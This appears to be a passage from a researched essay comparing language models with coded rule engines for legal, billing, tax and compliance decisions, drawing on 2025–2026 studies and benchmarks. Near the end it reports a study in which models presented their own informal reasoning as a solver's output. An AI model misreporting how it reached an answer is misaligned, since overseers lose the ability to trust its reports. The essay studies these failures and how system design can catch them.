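A language model can write the first draft of the rules for such an engine. In *Accurate Legal Reasoning at Scale*, Sójka and Kowalczyk (2026) describe a system built by their company, Delos AI, that translates a commercial contract into program logic before any transaction takes place. The logic is written in a format called Deterministic Autonomous Contract Language (DACL).

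One example is a transport contract with a diesel surcharge. The surcharge is 22% when diesel costs between $4.10 and $4.199, and 27% when it costs between $4.50 and $4.599. DACL stores the surcharge as a range clause, which assigns a result to each bracket of values. DACL's other building blocks are if-then conditions, pricing formulas, and procedures that carry out several steps in order. Each clause can have start and end dates, so a shipment in June gets the rates in force in June even if the parties later amend the contract.

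The translation has five stages. Software splits the contract into passages and selects those that contain calculations or conditions. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, translates these passages into DACL. Another AI agent writes and runs test cases, including extreme ones. Finally, legal engineers compare the result with the contract. The software also rejects overlapping brackets and warns about gaps between them.

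The main advantage of DACL's approach is that people can check the interpretation before it affects anyone. In the Polish pipeline, the model applies Article 515 again in every case and could get it right in one and wrong in the next. DACL makes such choices once, but a mistake the reviewers miss will recur in every transaction until someone corrects it.

Delos reports that the system has been in use for over a year and handles about 1,000 billing events a month under more than 150 agreements. Billing suits this approach because the facts, such as weights and dates, are often already in a database.

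Even here, a small model, GPT-5 mini, is used when a case comes up. It chooses the relevant clause, passes the facts to the engine and writes the reply. In the company's own test, the only two errors came from this model, which once chose the wrong clause and once left out some of the facts. A company could replace this model with a form for staff to fill in, but then people would again do the reading.

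*Compiled AI* (Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a study led by the company XY.AI Labs, combines the two approaches. A model writes the code for a whole workflow once, and the code must pass a series of tests before anyone uses it. While a case runs, the code can call a model only for narrow tasks, such as extracting fields from a document, and it fixes in advance when to call the model and what form the output must take. On a set of 5,680 invoices, this system scored 80.0% on key fields such as the invoice number and the total. Fixing the workflow made the order of steps predictable, but the system did no better on those fields than a model that handled each invoice in a single call.

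### Letting a score choose the branch: a compliance agent in Quebec

*An LLM-Based Agent for Legal Compliance Assessment* (Alaoui Ismaili and Dessureault, 2026) leaves much more to the model. Its ComplianceAgent checks whether a text, such as a policy or a public statement, complies with 13 legal instruments, including Quebec's privacy law and the Paris Agreement. The model gives the text a score between 0 and 1. If the score is above 0.80, the process ends. Otherwise the model rewrites the text up to three times, scoring it between attempts, and then writes a compliance label and an explanation. If the rewriting ends without a passing score, the program refers the case to a human reviewer, with high priority if the last score was below 0.40.

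Programmers wrote all of these branches in advance, so the check follows a fixed flow. However, the model's entire legal assessment goes into a single score, which determines the path. In the late appeal example, a reviewer can see from the stamp that the date is wrong. It is much harder to show that a score of 0.78 should have been 0.83. The model also writes a short explanation, but the code uses only the score.

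The arrangement limits what human reviewers see. If the model scores a text at 0.40, rewrites it and approves its own rewrite with a score of 0.90, the program does not refer either version to a reviewer.

The score also has a weak connection to the law. When the agent starts up, it searches the legal collection with the query "what are the key points of this document?" and has the model summarize the three closest of the 847 passages. It then uses this summary to score every text, whether about privacy or climate policy.

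In a test, the agent correctly classified all 15 invented statements. The ten non-compliant ones were blunt, such as an immediate embargo on all medicine exports to a fictional country, and scored 0.05 or less. The five compliant ones scored 0.90 or more. No scores fell in between, so any threshold from 0.05 to 0.85 would have produced the same result. Alaoui Ismaili and Dessureault acknowledge that the test does not show what happens in borderline cases. When they scored one compliant text five times, the results ranged from 0.88 to 0.95. If the scores of a text near the threshold varied as much, it would pass on some runs and fail on others.

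The Polish experiment gives another reason for caution. Karp and colleagues had GPT-4o grade the three exam judgments that the official jury had failed. It gave them 88, 90 and 85 points, where the jury had given 37, 30 and 8. A program that accepted every judgment GPT-4o scored at 50 points or more would have passed all three. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a newer model might grade more strictly.

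### When a legal judgment looks like a reading task

Most of the questions so far have had answers that a careful reader could find or calculate. Legal rules also contain open-textured terms, such as "reasonable", which no one can fully specify in advance. As *Metis AI* (2026) explains, the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart used "open texture" for the "penumbra of doubt" around a legal concept's "core of settled meaning". For example, a rule against vehicles in a park clearly applies to a delivery van, but it is less clear whether it applies to an ambulance or a wheelchair.

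A schema can make a question of fact and a question of judgement look identical. "Did the registry receive the appeal by 3 June?" and "Did the appellant have a reasonable excuse?" can both be fields with the permitted values "satisfied" and "not satisfied". But answering the second requires deciding how serious a problem must be to excuse a late appeal. If the model fills in that field, it makes this decision, although the trace records it as just another finding.

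Something similar can happen in the Default Assistant. One of its requirements is a declaration signed by someone with personal knowledge of the relevant business records. The model can find what the signer claims to know, but whether an employee of the third company to buy a debt can have personal knowledge of the original lender's records is a legal question. The court's own answer could change if its judges adopt the stricter reading of the hearsay rules that Worledge and colleagues mention. None of the cases in the student trial had a defective declaration, so the trial could not show how the assistant treats a doubtful one.

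The problem is greater in the design for German criminal cases in *Embedding Doctrinal Evaluation Logic in Legal AI* (Herrmann and Breitinger, 2026). German lawyers examine the elements of an offense in a set order, and the design enforces that order with coded constraints. In the main example, a suspect threatens in a chat to publish private images unless the victim pays. The victim refuses to pay, so the constraints close the path for completed extortion and open the one for attempted extortion. At each step, the model would assess one element, such as intent, and answer "satisfied, not satisfied, or unresolved".

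Herrmann and Breitinger have not yet built the system, but they have begun to collect the constraints. One researcher spent about 61 hours on 134 pages of a 632-page textbook, producing a structure with 161 nodes and 272 constraints. All of that work fixes the order of the questions. Under this design, the model would still give the first answer on whether the suspect intended to extort money, which may be the most disputed question in the case.

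### The case for sending open-textured terms to a person

Linna and Linna (2025) argue in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* that legislators use words such as "reasonable" and "fair" deliberately, so that courts can decide case by case. To apply these words, a judge needs an understanding of social norms, ethics and common sense that nobody has written down in full. Better retrieval can't supply this understanding, because there may be no document to retrieve. Splitting the question among several models doesn't solve the problem either, because there is no complete list of factors to divide up.

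Linna and Linna also discuss the burden of proof, the rule that determines who loses when the evidence is too weak to establish a fact. A judge has to recognize when the evidence is too weak. They say language models are poor at this because the models often express high confidence in wrong answers. Adding "unresolved" to the permitted values, as the German design does, helps only if the model chooses it in such cases.

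In *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) use "ambiguity collapse" for cases in which a term has several legitimate interpretations and the model settles on one, without the debate that people would normally have about it. An official who sees only "not satisfied" may not realize that the model chose between interpretations, or that the choice involved a value judgment. Judges have to justify their interpretations, and the parties can contest them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues worry that when a model settles the meaning instead, some of the power to interpret passes to the companies that designed and deployed it.

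The choice of model can affect the answer, too. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes an experiment in which five models judged whether responses complied with a set of rules. For many of the rules, the models disagreed about some responses. The rules were principles for AI behavior, so the result may not carry over to statutes, but the task of applying a general rule to a particular text is similar. If a court switched to a new model, its reading of "reasonable" could change without anyone deciding that it should.

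Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that humans and institutions also "collapse ambiguity all the time". A research attorney with four minutes per case has little time to consider rival interpretations, and two attorneys may read the same term differently. Sending every vague term to a person would bring back much of the work the system was supposed to reduce.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues answer that a model's preferences operate on a much larger scale, and that people tend to treat its output as final. Institutions also usually have procedures for identifying who made a decision and challenging it. This answer is convincing for a judge who gives written reasons, but weaker for a hurried official who ticks a box, because the affected person learns no more from the tick than from the model's "not satisfied".

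### The case for letting the model propose an answer

One philosophical argument for giving the model a larger role comes from *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), which draws on the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. It holds that language models learn what words mean from how the public uses them, and so seem able to take part in the practice of law. *Metis AI* also uses Wittgenstein, but to argue for human judgment, because a community's continuing practice, rather than the text of a rule, settles what the rule means in a new case. A model trained on that practice may predict well what judges would decide, but no judge has taken responsibility for the predicted decision.

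A more practical argument is that models can bring together what courts have already decided. *Automating Legal Interpretation with LLMs* (2025) describes a method in which a model reads past rulings on a vague term and extracts the judges' reasons, such as why a certain place did or did not count as a "dwelling". The model then drafts an interpretation based on those reasons. An official with a heavy caseload would rarely have time to do this research.

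Linna and Linna object that two cases are comparable only if they are alike in legally relevant ways, and that deciding which similarities are relevant requires judgment. The method should therefore work best for terms that courts have applied many times to similar facts. It helps less in unusual cases, where officials are most likely to want help.

The form of the model's proposal also matters. *Speaking of Language* (2026) reports that leading models' interpretations correlate to some extent with people's, but that the models can still give implausible answers when they must answer yes or no. It suggests that models, if they are useful for interpretation at all, are probably best at producing arguments for and against a position, which a judge then evaluates critically. Seeing arguments on both sides may also make it harder for a reviewer to accept the model's view without thinking. In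 the Los Angeles trial, the assistant recommended one answer, and students sometimes accepted it when it was wrong.

### Dividing the question

A system does not have to leave a vague term entirely to the model or to a person. *XAI-LAW* (2026) describes a logic program that gives a vague concept a range of possible meanings. In one example, the difference between robbery and snatch theft depends on how closely the stolen object was attached to the victim's body. Attachment has no objective measure, so the program works out a separate result for each level of it. New evidence, such as a photograph that shows a gap between a handbag and the victim's waist, can rule out some levels. If the remaining levels all lead to the same result, nobody has to settle the exact meaning; otherwise, a person can see how the result depends on the choice.

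The 1983 British nationality program used a simpler version of this idea when it returned the answer that Peter was a citizen if he was of good character.

Code can also check some features of an argument about an open-textured term. *Closing the Loop* (2026) suggests that even if there is no single correct answer, software could verify that the argument addresses every required factor, in the right order, with valid links between the steps. This would catch a decision that omitted a required factor, but not one that gave a factor the wrong weight.

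In the late appeal example, suppose the appellant had been in hospital until 3 June, the last day for appealing. The model could report the dates of the hospital stay and quote the medical certificate. Code could calculate that the appeal arrived two days after the appellant left hospital. The model could then list arguments on both sides, and a person would decide whether the excuse was reasonable. If many such cases came up, the tribunal might adopt a policy that a hospital stay on the last day always excuses a delay of up to a week. Code could apply that policy without anyone having to decide whether each excuse was reasonable. People would still have made the legal judgment when they wrote the policy, and an appellant could read and challenge it.

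## Is code more reliable than the model at ordering steps and applying rules?

A tribunal that lets code apply its policy on hospital stays expects code to make fewer mistakes than a model would. If it uses a fixed flow, it also expects code to be better at choosing the next step. But a system can use code for one of these tasks and a model for the other. In Delos's billing system, a small model chooses the relevant clause and code applies it. In the Default Assistant, code chooses every step and the model judges whether the evidence satisfies the requirement.

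### How small errors add up

The usual argument for letting code order the steps is that small error rates compound over many choices. Suppose an agent makes 20 choices in a case, such as which document to open next or whether to stop searching, and gets each one right 99% of the time. If the choices are independent, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. With 50 choices, it is about 61%. In general, if each of n independent choices has a chance p of being right, the chance that all of them are right is pⁿ.

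Qi and colleagues conclude that a better model cannot solve the problem. A better model raises p, but a long enough task will still go wrong, whereas a loop in ordinary code runs the right number of times however long the task is. That is correct, but not every task is long. If p is 99.9%, the model gets all 20 choices right 98% of the time, and the late appeal took only five steps.

The formula also treats every wrong choice as final. An agent that opens the wrong document may notice and open another. If it corrects nine in ten of its mistakes, only one choice in a thousand stays wrong, and the 82% again becomes 98%. Qi and colleagues reply that a retry is one more choice by the model, so retries lower the error rate but do not limit the total.

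If a fixed flow needs 20 findings from a model that gets each one right 99% of the time, all 20 will also be right in only 82% of cases. Code removes errors in ordering but not errors in reading, so it helps more when ordering errors are the more common kind.

### Travel plans and computer screens

In *Blueprint First, Model Second*, Qiu, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested a design in which an expert writes the procedure as code, and the code calls the model for limited tasks. They used TravelPlanner, a benchmark for planning trips that meet user requirements and common-sense rules. The team, which works at Alibaba, also reports two working systems of this type that diagnose software incidents.

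This design passed 35.56% of the tasks. ATLAS, a system of cooperating agents, passed 18.00% with the same model, Claude Sonnet 4. The code-controlled plans violated 11 constraints, and the ATLAS plans violated 275. These counts may cover different numbers of tasks. Qiu and colleagues describe the 275 as a figure per 1,000 tasks, but a 35.56% pass rate equals 64 successes in 180 tasks. If the 11 violations occurred in 180 tasks, the rate would be about 61 per 1,000, still less than a quarter of the ATLAS rate.

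Much of that drop probably came from having code check the constraints, rather than from the order of the steps. In the code-controlled design, the program raises an error if a plan uses the same restaurant twice, for example, whereas ATLAS relies on written instructions that its agents can fail to follow. Four types of violation disappeared because code enforced the rule, though almost two-thirds of the plans still failed. The experiment therefore supports using code to check rules at least as much as it supports using code to order steps.

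Qi and colleagues, from City University of Hong Kong and Tencent, tested their own design on OSWorld, a benchmark in which a model operates a computer through its screen. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, their program completed 86.8% of the tasks in 15 steps. When the same model controlled its own loop, it completed 72.1% with up to 100 steps. The 72.1% figure comes from the benchmark's public leaderboard, so the two systems may differ in their instructions and tools as well as in what controls the loop. Their design is also looser than a fixed flow, so we can't tell from its score how a fully fixed flow would perform.

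Neither is a legal task. A travel plan, like a court filing, must satisfy a list of rules, but travel planning does not involve reading 55 pages of scanned evidence.

### Where agents did better

Some comparisons favor an agent over fixed rules. *NeuroPilot* (2026) describes a pipeline for brain scans in which an agent decides what kind of scan each file contains and how to process it. One test replaced the agent with hard-coded rules for these decisions and kept the rest of the pipeline the same. The agent chose the right processing for all 1,720 subjects, while the rules did so for 81.0%. When the two versions converted the files of 1,600 subjects, both reported success every time, but the output was valid for 94.9% of subjects with the agent and 86.6% with the rules, which had lost data without warning.

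However, the hard-coded version had no language model. It used keywords and file headers to interpret unfamiliar material, a job that a fixed flow gives to the model. Such a flow could call a model to classify each scan and then have code check the output. The test is therefore better evidence against using keywords to interpret material than against using code to order the steps.

*Automating Computational Reproducibility in Social Science* (2026) is more relevant to the point about repair. The task was to get the code behind published research to work again. Qwen3-Coder succeeded more often as an agent than in a workflow that simply prompted it for a solution. The study attributes the difference partly to the agent's greater interaction and control. An agent that can run a program can test its repair immediately. Legal files seldom give such feedback. If a model reads the wrong account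 statement, it gets no error message, and only a contradiction elsewhere in the file can reveal the mistake.

*Towards a Virtual Neuroscientist* (2026) reports that an agent that designed its own analysis of brain images made better predictions than predefined workflows. The agent also chose different software and methods on different runs. A researcher may accept this variation if the predictions are good, but a court would find it harder to explain why two similar files had gone through different checks.

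*Performance, Scalability and Maintenance* (2026) is the closest of these comparisons to office work. It compared a conventional coded robot with an agent doing the same job on a healthcare portal. They completed the process equally well, but the agent produced more false positives, and its results varied between two rounds on the same patients. The portal's layout did not change during the study, so the study could not test whether the agent adapts better to changes.

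### From one review to a whole route

*The Last Human Gate* (Canale, 2026) measures how errors add up in an administrative process. Before a company buys or builds software, several departments may have to approve the project. Canale generated 300 fictional projects, each with a file of contracts, supplier records, technical designs and test results. Each project goes through five or six reviews, or "gates", such as legal, security and procurement, making 1,700 reviews in total. At each gate, a model inspects the file and returns a decision, its findings, the actions required and quotations as evidence. The model passes a gate only if every part of its answer is right, and it completes a project's route only if it passes every gate.

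| Reviewer | Gates passed | Routes completed | Routes expected if failures were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 94.98% | 76.92% | about 75% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 83.29% | 42.33% | about 36% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 74.18% | 24.67% | about 19% |
| Coded rules | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The last column applies the pⁿ formula to the gate results. Canale warns against this calculation because failures at different gates may be connected. The models completed more routes than the formula predicts, which suggests that failures cluster in certain projects. But its predictions are still close, and a reviewer that passes five gates in six completes fewer than half of the routes.

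These failures had little to do with the order of the steps. Canale's program fixes the order of the gates and runs all of them, although the model chooses which records to inspect at each one. Gemini made the right decision at all of its 1,694 gates, and all 85 of its failures concerned the quoted evidence. When Canale rescored the results to accept quotations with the right values in a different order or number format, Gemini's completed routes rose from 77% to 95%. A program could avoid many such failures by copying the quotation from the file, as the Default Assistant does.

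The other two models also made some wrong decisions. Luna approved a project at the legal gate although a required data-processing agreement was missing. DeepSeek submitted a placeholder answer when the program forced it to finish a review, and that answer approved a network design the rules prohibited. The second mistake is partly a flaw in the program's design, since a program can treat a review as unfinished instead of forcing an answer.

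The coded rules passed every gate, but this was almost inevitable. They received the facts in structured form instead of having to find them in documents, and the program that defined the rules also defined the correct answers.

### Taxes and benefits

The same limitation affects PolicyEngine's *PolicyBench* (2026), which tests how well models apply tax and benefit rules. PolicyEngine develops software that calculates taxes and benefits from coded rules. The benchmark describes 100 US households and covers 18 outputs, such as the tax a household owes or a benefit it should receive. On 30 September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol ranked first of 46 models, with 95.0% of the amounts exactly right, and Claude Opus 5.5 was second with 93.7%.

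The reference answers come from PolicyEngine's own rule engine, so no model can outscore it. If the engine applies the law incorrectly on some point, a model that applies it correctly is marked wrong. The remaining 5% therefore measures disagreement with the engine, and some of it could come from errors in the engine.

One wrong amount in 20 is still a lot for a household. If errors fell at random, all 18 amounts would be right for only about 40% of households. Errors probably cluster here too, so the true share is likely higher.

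The scores also depend on details a user might never notice. GPT-6.1 Sol, which OpenAI released a week after GPT-6 Sol, scored 90.6%. Claude Opus 5 scored 90.0% when using a fixed answer template was optional, but 84.0% when the benchmark required it, because the requirement switched off the model's extended reasoning. Developers of fixed flows rely on such templates, so they should check whether the way they enforce them makes the answers worse.

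PolicyBench supplies prepared facts about each household. The *DAYJOB* tax benchmark from Surge AI, which also sells data to AI developers, instead gives agents 1,789 files of client records across 50 professional assignments. The agents must investigate the records and identify issues the client may have overlooked. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did best, passing 10.8% of attempts, although it got 92.1% of the amounts right on PolicyBench. The two scores are on different scales, because a DAYJOB attempt must satisfy 95% of the grading criteria to pass. Still, a model that calculates tax well from prepared facts may be far from doing a tax adviser's job. A rule engine would not close that gap, because someone still has to give it the facts.

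### Exceptions to exceptions

An average over many calculations can hide particular kinds of rule that models find hard. Simpson and colleagues, whose company Aethis sells a rule engine, studied rules of the form "A is required unless B applies, unless C overrides B". One of their tests uses an invented law on spacecraft crews:

1. An applicant needs at least 500 flight hours and a pilot's license.
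2. Applicants aged 60 or over are exempt from this requirement.
3. The age exemption does not apply to orbital missions.
4. Anyone with at least 1,000 flight hours is exempt, whatever their age or mission.

If A, B, C and D stand for the conditions in these four rules, an applicant passes when A is true, when B is true and C is false, or when D is true. A 59-year-old with 1,000 flight hours and no license fails the first rule and is too young for the second, but the fourth rule exempts them. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected this applicant in all three runs. GPT-5.4 was right every time.

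Opus 4.6 was right in 61 of the 68 cases based on this law. In the other seven, it rejected someone who qualified. The team reran those seven cases ten times each, and all 70 answers were wrong, so a majority vote would not have helped. The team then told the model to evaluate each exemption separately. Wrongful rejections fell from seven to four, but the model also accepted 20 applicants who did not qualify, including one with 499 flight hours where the law required 500. Correct answers fell from 61 to 44.

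In April, the team repeated the original test with the same prompt and the same model name, and Opus 4.6 got 67 of the 68 cases right. The newer Opus 4.7 got all 68 right, while Sonnet 4.6 fell from 62 to 60. The rise in GPT-5.4's score on the insurance questions, mentioned earlier, happened over the same month.

Chance could explain a difference of two cases, but it is unlikely to explain the change in Opus 4.6, which had failed 70 times out of 70. Simpson and colleagues infer that the model changed without an announcement. That is plausible, although the company's own test software has also caused errors. An earlier version of the paper gave GPT-5.3 a score of 27% on one set of cases because the software had cut off some answers, and the corrected score is 64%. The team has also withdrawn a result that it could not reproduce.

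Whatever the cause, an agency that had tested Opus 4.6 in March would have had an outdated list of its weaknesses by April. The change was mostly an improvement, but Sonnet declined slightly, so an agency cannot assume that future changes will be improvements.

Aethis then wrote 20 harder insurance cases, designed to be difficult for models. The person who wrote them is not a lawyer. Aethis's engine got all 20 right, as did GPT-5.4 when set to reason before answering. GPT-5.4 on its default setting and Sonnet 4.6 each got 19, and Opus 4.7 got 18. In the original cases, answers counted as correct if they agreed with the company's own coded rules, so the engine's perfect score on those cases, like the one in PolicyBench, is little evidence of accuracy.

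### A test that the company did not write

Simpson and colleagues also used LegalBench, a public collection of legal reasoning tasks from other researchers. This comparison is fairer because the engine could do worse than the models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read each case and supplied the facts, and the engine applied a coded rule to them. The team compared this combination with three models that each answered the whole question alone.

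One task is to decide whether a piece of evidence is hearsay. Roughly, a statement is hearsay under the US federal rules if someone made it outside the current court proceedings and a party offers it to prove that its content is true. In the combined system, the model answers separate questions and code combines the answers.

The percentages below come from adding up the results that Simpson and colleagues report for each task.

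| System | Three tasks that Aethis chose (99 cases) | Six tasks drawn at random (850 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 with the engine | 97.0% | 94.6% |
| Opus 4.7 alone | 88.9% | 93.1% |
| Sonnet 4.6 alone | 75.8% | 93.6% |
| GPT-5.4 alone | 89.9% | 59.5% |

Over all 949 cases, the combination was significantly more accurate than each model. But much of its advantage over the Claude models comes from the three tasks in the first column. Aethis chose those tasks because their rules have several parts, which suits its engine, and refined its system while looking at the test cases. On the random tasks, the combination's lead over Opus and Sonnet is about one percentage point and not statistically significant.

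GPT-5.4's low score on the random tasks is mostly due to the prompt. On one of them, which asks about a type of contract clause, the model answered "yes" in 304 of 308 cases. Removing the worked examples from the prompt raised the model's accuracy on that task from 53.9% to 92.9%. The combined system scored 97.4%.

The engine also helped the stronger model less. On the hearsay task, it raised Sonnet's accuracy by about 14 points and Opus's by three. If this pattern continues, the accuracy gain from splitting a rule into parts will shrink as models improve.

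### A contract with 76 outcomes

The largest gap between code and recent models was reported by Delos, which sells the DACL system. Sójka and Kowalczyk tested DACL on 400 invented transactions under four real commercial contracts. It was right on 99.5% of them, while GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro scored between 58.0% and 82.8%. The reference answers came from code that the team wrote independently of the DACL version, with lawyers and other experts interpreting the contracts. This is a better test than one that uses the engine's own output as the reference, although the same company wrote both versions.

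Most of the models had no trouble with an energy contract that consists of one pricing formula. The hardest was the transport contract with the diesel surcharge, whose rates and surcharge brackets produce 76 outcomes. DACL scored 98% on it, and the models scored between 22% and 46%. The models rarely made arithmetic mistakes. In 71% of their errors, they used the wrong input, for example by applying the rate for one weight class to a shipment in another. As with the nested exceptions, the difficulty was keeping track of which rule applied.

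The models had to work from the full text of the contract every time. Sójka and Kowalczyk accept that a system that first retrieved the relevant clauses would have been a stronger baseline, though they doubt it would have helped much with the transport contract. The models also date from late 2025, so the gap may be smaller now.

DACL's engine is consistent by design, although the small model that supplies it with the clause and the facts can still vary.

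In the same test, DACL used 1.35 million tokens (words or parts of words) to process the 400 transactions, about a tenth of the 13.44 million that GPT-5.2 used on its medium reasoning setting. A transaction under the transport contract took 27 seconds with DACL and about 164 seconds with the models that reasoned at length. These figures leave out the work of translating the contracts and having legal engineers check the result. That work is worthwhile only if a company uses the same contract many times.

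For many public bodies, the price of the model may not matter much. GPT-6 Sol cost 2.7 cents per household on PolicyBench, so 30,000 households would cost about $810. GPT-6 Luna cost 0.2 cents per household and got 92.1% of the amounts right. Four minutes of an attorney's time costs far more than running either model on one household.

### Should the model solve the problem or translate it?

DACL translates the contract before any transaction takes place. Another approach is to have the model translate each new case into logical statements and let a program called a solver draw the conclusion. Two studies from 2026 compare this second approach with asking the model for the answer directly.

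*Reasoners or Translators* (Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues, 2026), a study done at the financial data company Bloomberg, compares two ways of using a model to answer questions about short US tax cases. Some questions ask for the amount of tax, and others ask whether a statement about the case is true. In the direct method, the model reads the rules and the case and answers. In the other, the model turns the case into facts in Prolog, the language of the 1983 nationality program, and Prolog applies rules that people coded by hand.

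| Model | Tax amounts, direct | Tax amounts, with Prolog | True or false, direct | True or false, with Prolog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 82.3% | 83.5% | 82.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 41.7% | 81.3% | 85.7% | 83.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 82.3% | 83.3% | 93.8% | 85.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.3% | 87.5% | 94.9% | 86.8% |

For tax amounts, Prolog added 72 percentage points to GPT-4o's score but only one to GPT-5.1's. Scores with Prolog hardly changed from the older models to the newer ones, while scores from answering directly rose to nearly the same level. Prolog still added almost 15 points to GPT-5.2's score, so the benefit varies among newer models.

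On the true-or-false questions, the direct method outperformed Prolog with every model. The difference comes mainly from questions that involve no calculation, such as whether one person is another's dependent. Prolog can use a fact only if the model has stated it in the form the rules require, so a small omission in the translation can change the answer. A model that reads the case directly can often infer the missing fact.

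Some of the direct scores may reflect memory, because these cases have been public since 2020. Kordjamshidi and colleagues tested this by asking models to pick out the original wording of a case from altered versions. After a correction for guessing, Gemini 3 Pro scored over 90% and GPT-4o less than 30%. They then changed the numbers in both the rules and the cases. On true-or-false questions that involve calculation, Gemini's direct accuracy fell from 99% to 75%, while its accuracy with Prolog stayed at 98%. On tax amounts, accuracy fell with both methods, from 81% to 73% directly and from 88% to 81% with Prolog.

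This suggests that the combined method handles changes in the law better, such as the yearly changes to tax law. But in the new true-or-false questions, the false amounts differed from the correct tax by only 1% to 5%, so the questions may have been harder. The new correct answers also came from the same Prolog rules that the combined method uses.

Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026), in *Know Your Limits*, found less benefit from a solver. They gave five models clauses from real confidentiality agreements and asked whether a statement followed from the clause, contradicted it, or did neither. Here the models had to translate everything into logic, including the clause. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 63.1% of the time when it answered directly. It reached 83.0% when it translated the text into logic and then worked out the answer itself, but only 74.5% when a solver worked out the answer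 from the translation. For the other four models, the solver's answers were less accurate than the direct answers.

A solver uses only the assumptions that someone has written down. For example, one clause covered information in whatever form a party disclosed or recorded it. A lawyer would probably conclude that this includes spoken information, but that strictly follows only if speech counts as a form, which the clause doesn't say. Wang and colleagues relabeled the questions to match this strict standard. That should have favored the solver, so its weak results are mostly due to bad translations. A court that wanted the ordinary legal reading would have even more reason to be careful with this method.

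The study also found that models misreported how they had reached their answers. Each model was prompted to classify the statement by running the solver, but models sometimes reasoned informally and presented the result as the solver's, when the real solver gave a different answer. This happened in 15.3% of cases with GPT-OSS-120B and 52.5% with Qwen2.5-72B, or 28.6% for Qwen after excluding invalid inputs. In a fixed flow, code runs the solver and passes on its output, so the model cannot invent a result. The translation could still be wrong, but the record would show what the solver received and returned.

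### How much of the advantage is left?

When the rules are clear and the facts are prepared, the best models are now nearly as accurate as code. On tax amounts, the gap was 72 points for GPT-4o but only one point for GPT-5.1 by late 2025. The leading model on PolicyBench disagrees with the engine on one amount in 20. The failures on nested exceptions that Aethis reported in March 2026 had mostly disappeared a month later. Models may still lag behind code on contracts with dozens of branches, but the only evidence is a company's test of models that are now a year old. An agency that chooses coded rules today because models cannot apply rules may find that this reason no longer holds after the next model release.

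Other reasons to use code do not depend on the gap. A program written to check for a sworn declaration before the chain of title will do so in every case. A coded 30-day limit gives the same result from month to month, and if it is wrong, a programmer can correct it in one place and rerun the old cases. Rerunning a case may be impossible with a commercial model. Aethis could not repeat its tests of GPT-5.3 because OpenAI had withdrawn the model between March and April.

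An agency could get some of this stability without coded rules by running an open model on its own computers and never updating it, but it would miss later improvements. A fixed flow that calls a commercial model is only partly stable, because the provider can change the model that reads the documents. The code would still do the 30-day calculation the same way, but the changed model might extract a different date from the same document.

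For an agency that handles thousands of similar cases, choosing between a model and code is partly a choice between two patterns of error. A model that misapplies a rule in 5% of cases may do so in cases that are hard to predict, and the next update may change which cases it gets wrong. A coding error recurs in every case it affects, but once someone finds it, the agency can identify and reopen all of those cases.

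## What happens when the model misreads a document?

The registry stamped the late appeal on 5 June, two days after the deadline. Suppose the model misreads the date as 3 June. This is still a valid date, so it passes the schema check. The code then calculates that the appeal arrived on the last permitted day and raises no flag, so the tribunal hears an appeal that came too late. Every other step worked, and the program will produce the same result whenever it receives the same finding.

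A misreading that creates a false defect is easier to catch than one that hides a real defect. If the model makes a timely appeal look late, the code raises a flag, and a reviewer who opens the page will see the right date. If a misreading hides a defect, the code raises no flag, so nobody has a reason to open the file.

### From the search to the quotation

A finding can be wrong because the search gave the model the wrong document. Suppose the appellant had also sent a request for documents, which the registry stamped on 2 June. If the search returns that page instead of the appeal letter, the model can read the stamp correctly and still report the wrong filing date. Tests on prepared text do not reveal this problem. The models that Karp and colleagues tested on Polish procurement appeals never got a filing date wrong, but the team notes that exam descriptions state the relevant details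 clearly. In a real case, someone has to find those details in a collection of documents.

According to de Martim (2026), in *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity*, systems that use retrieval tend to cite real legal documents, but in outdated or incomplete versions. For example, an item in Article 150 of the Brazilian constitution names "religious entities and temples of any cult", but it has no legal effect without the clauses above it, which contain the prohibition and identify the public bodies it binds. A search for similar text may return the item without those clauses. Amendments are also difficult to handle because they usually state only the new wording, so a program has to piece together the text in force on a given date. The paper is theoretical and does not measure how often such errors happen. A fixed flow can avoid many of them if programmers put the right provision into the prompt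 in advance, as the Polish team did, but someone then has to keep that provision up to date.

Even when the model is given the right page, a bad scan can introduce errors. If character recognition reads the 5 in a stamped date as a 3, neither the model nor a quotation check like the one in the Default Assistant receives the correct date.

Even a clean copy of the right page may carry several dates, and the model may pick the wrong one. The appeal letter, for example, has 1 June at the top and 5 June on the stamp. A misreading can also cause errors in later steps. In the Polish pipeline, one early question is whether the contract notice appeared in the national bulletin or the EU's journal. All four models got this wrong in one of the 101 cases. The program uses the answer in its questions about the time limit and the fee, so one misreading can make both results wrong.

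Finally, a genuine quotation may not support the finding. A courier's receipt in the file might say "Received 2 June", meaning that the courier collected the parcel that day. The words are in the file and contain a date, but they do not show when the registry received the parcel.

### When the schema forces an answer

The Polish schema requires a start date even when the description does not include one, so the model may have to guess. The code cannot distinguish a guessed date from one the model found in the description, and it will calculate an exact deadline from either.

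Another part of the same pipeline avoids this by letting the model label an appellant's allegation "undecidable" when facts are missing or contradictory. Karp and colleagues added the label because an unfounded allegation leads to dismissal, whereas a missing fact would normally lead the Chamber to ask for more information.

A schema for the late appeal could permit "not found" in the same way. It could also distinguish "no stamp on these pages", "stamp illegible" and "more than one stamp", since a clerk would respond differently to each. A missing stamp might mean that the search had failed, and an illegible one might mean that someone should look at the paper original.

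"Not stated" is often the right answer. In the contract benchmark that Zhang and colleagues used, the correct label for 903 of 2,091 judgments (43%) is that the contract does not mention the point. A schema that offered only "supported" and "contradicted" would have made all 903 answers wrong.

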